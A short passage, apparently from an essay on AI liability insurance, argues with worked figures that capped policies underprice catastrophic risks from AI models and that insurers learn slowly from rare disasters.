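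That incentive is weakest for the largest disasters. Suppose a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $100 billion of damage. The expected damage is then $100 million a year. If the policy pays out at most $1 billion, the insurer expects to pay only $1 million a year, so the price reflects 1% of the expected harm. Insurers also learn slowly from rare events. An insurer that priced its policy for a 1 in 1,000 annual risk when the true risk was 1 in 100 would still have about a 90% chance of going ten years without a claim.
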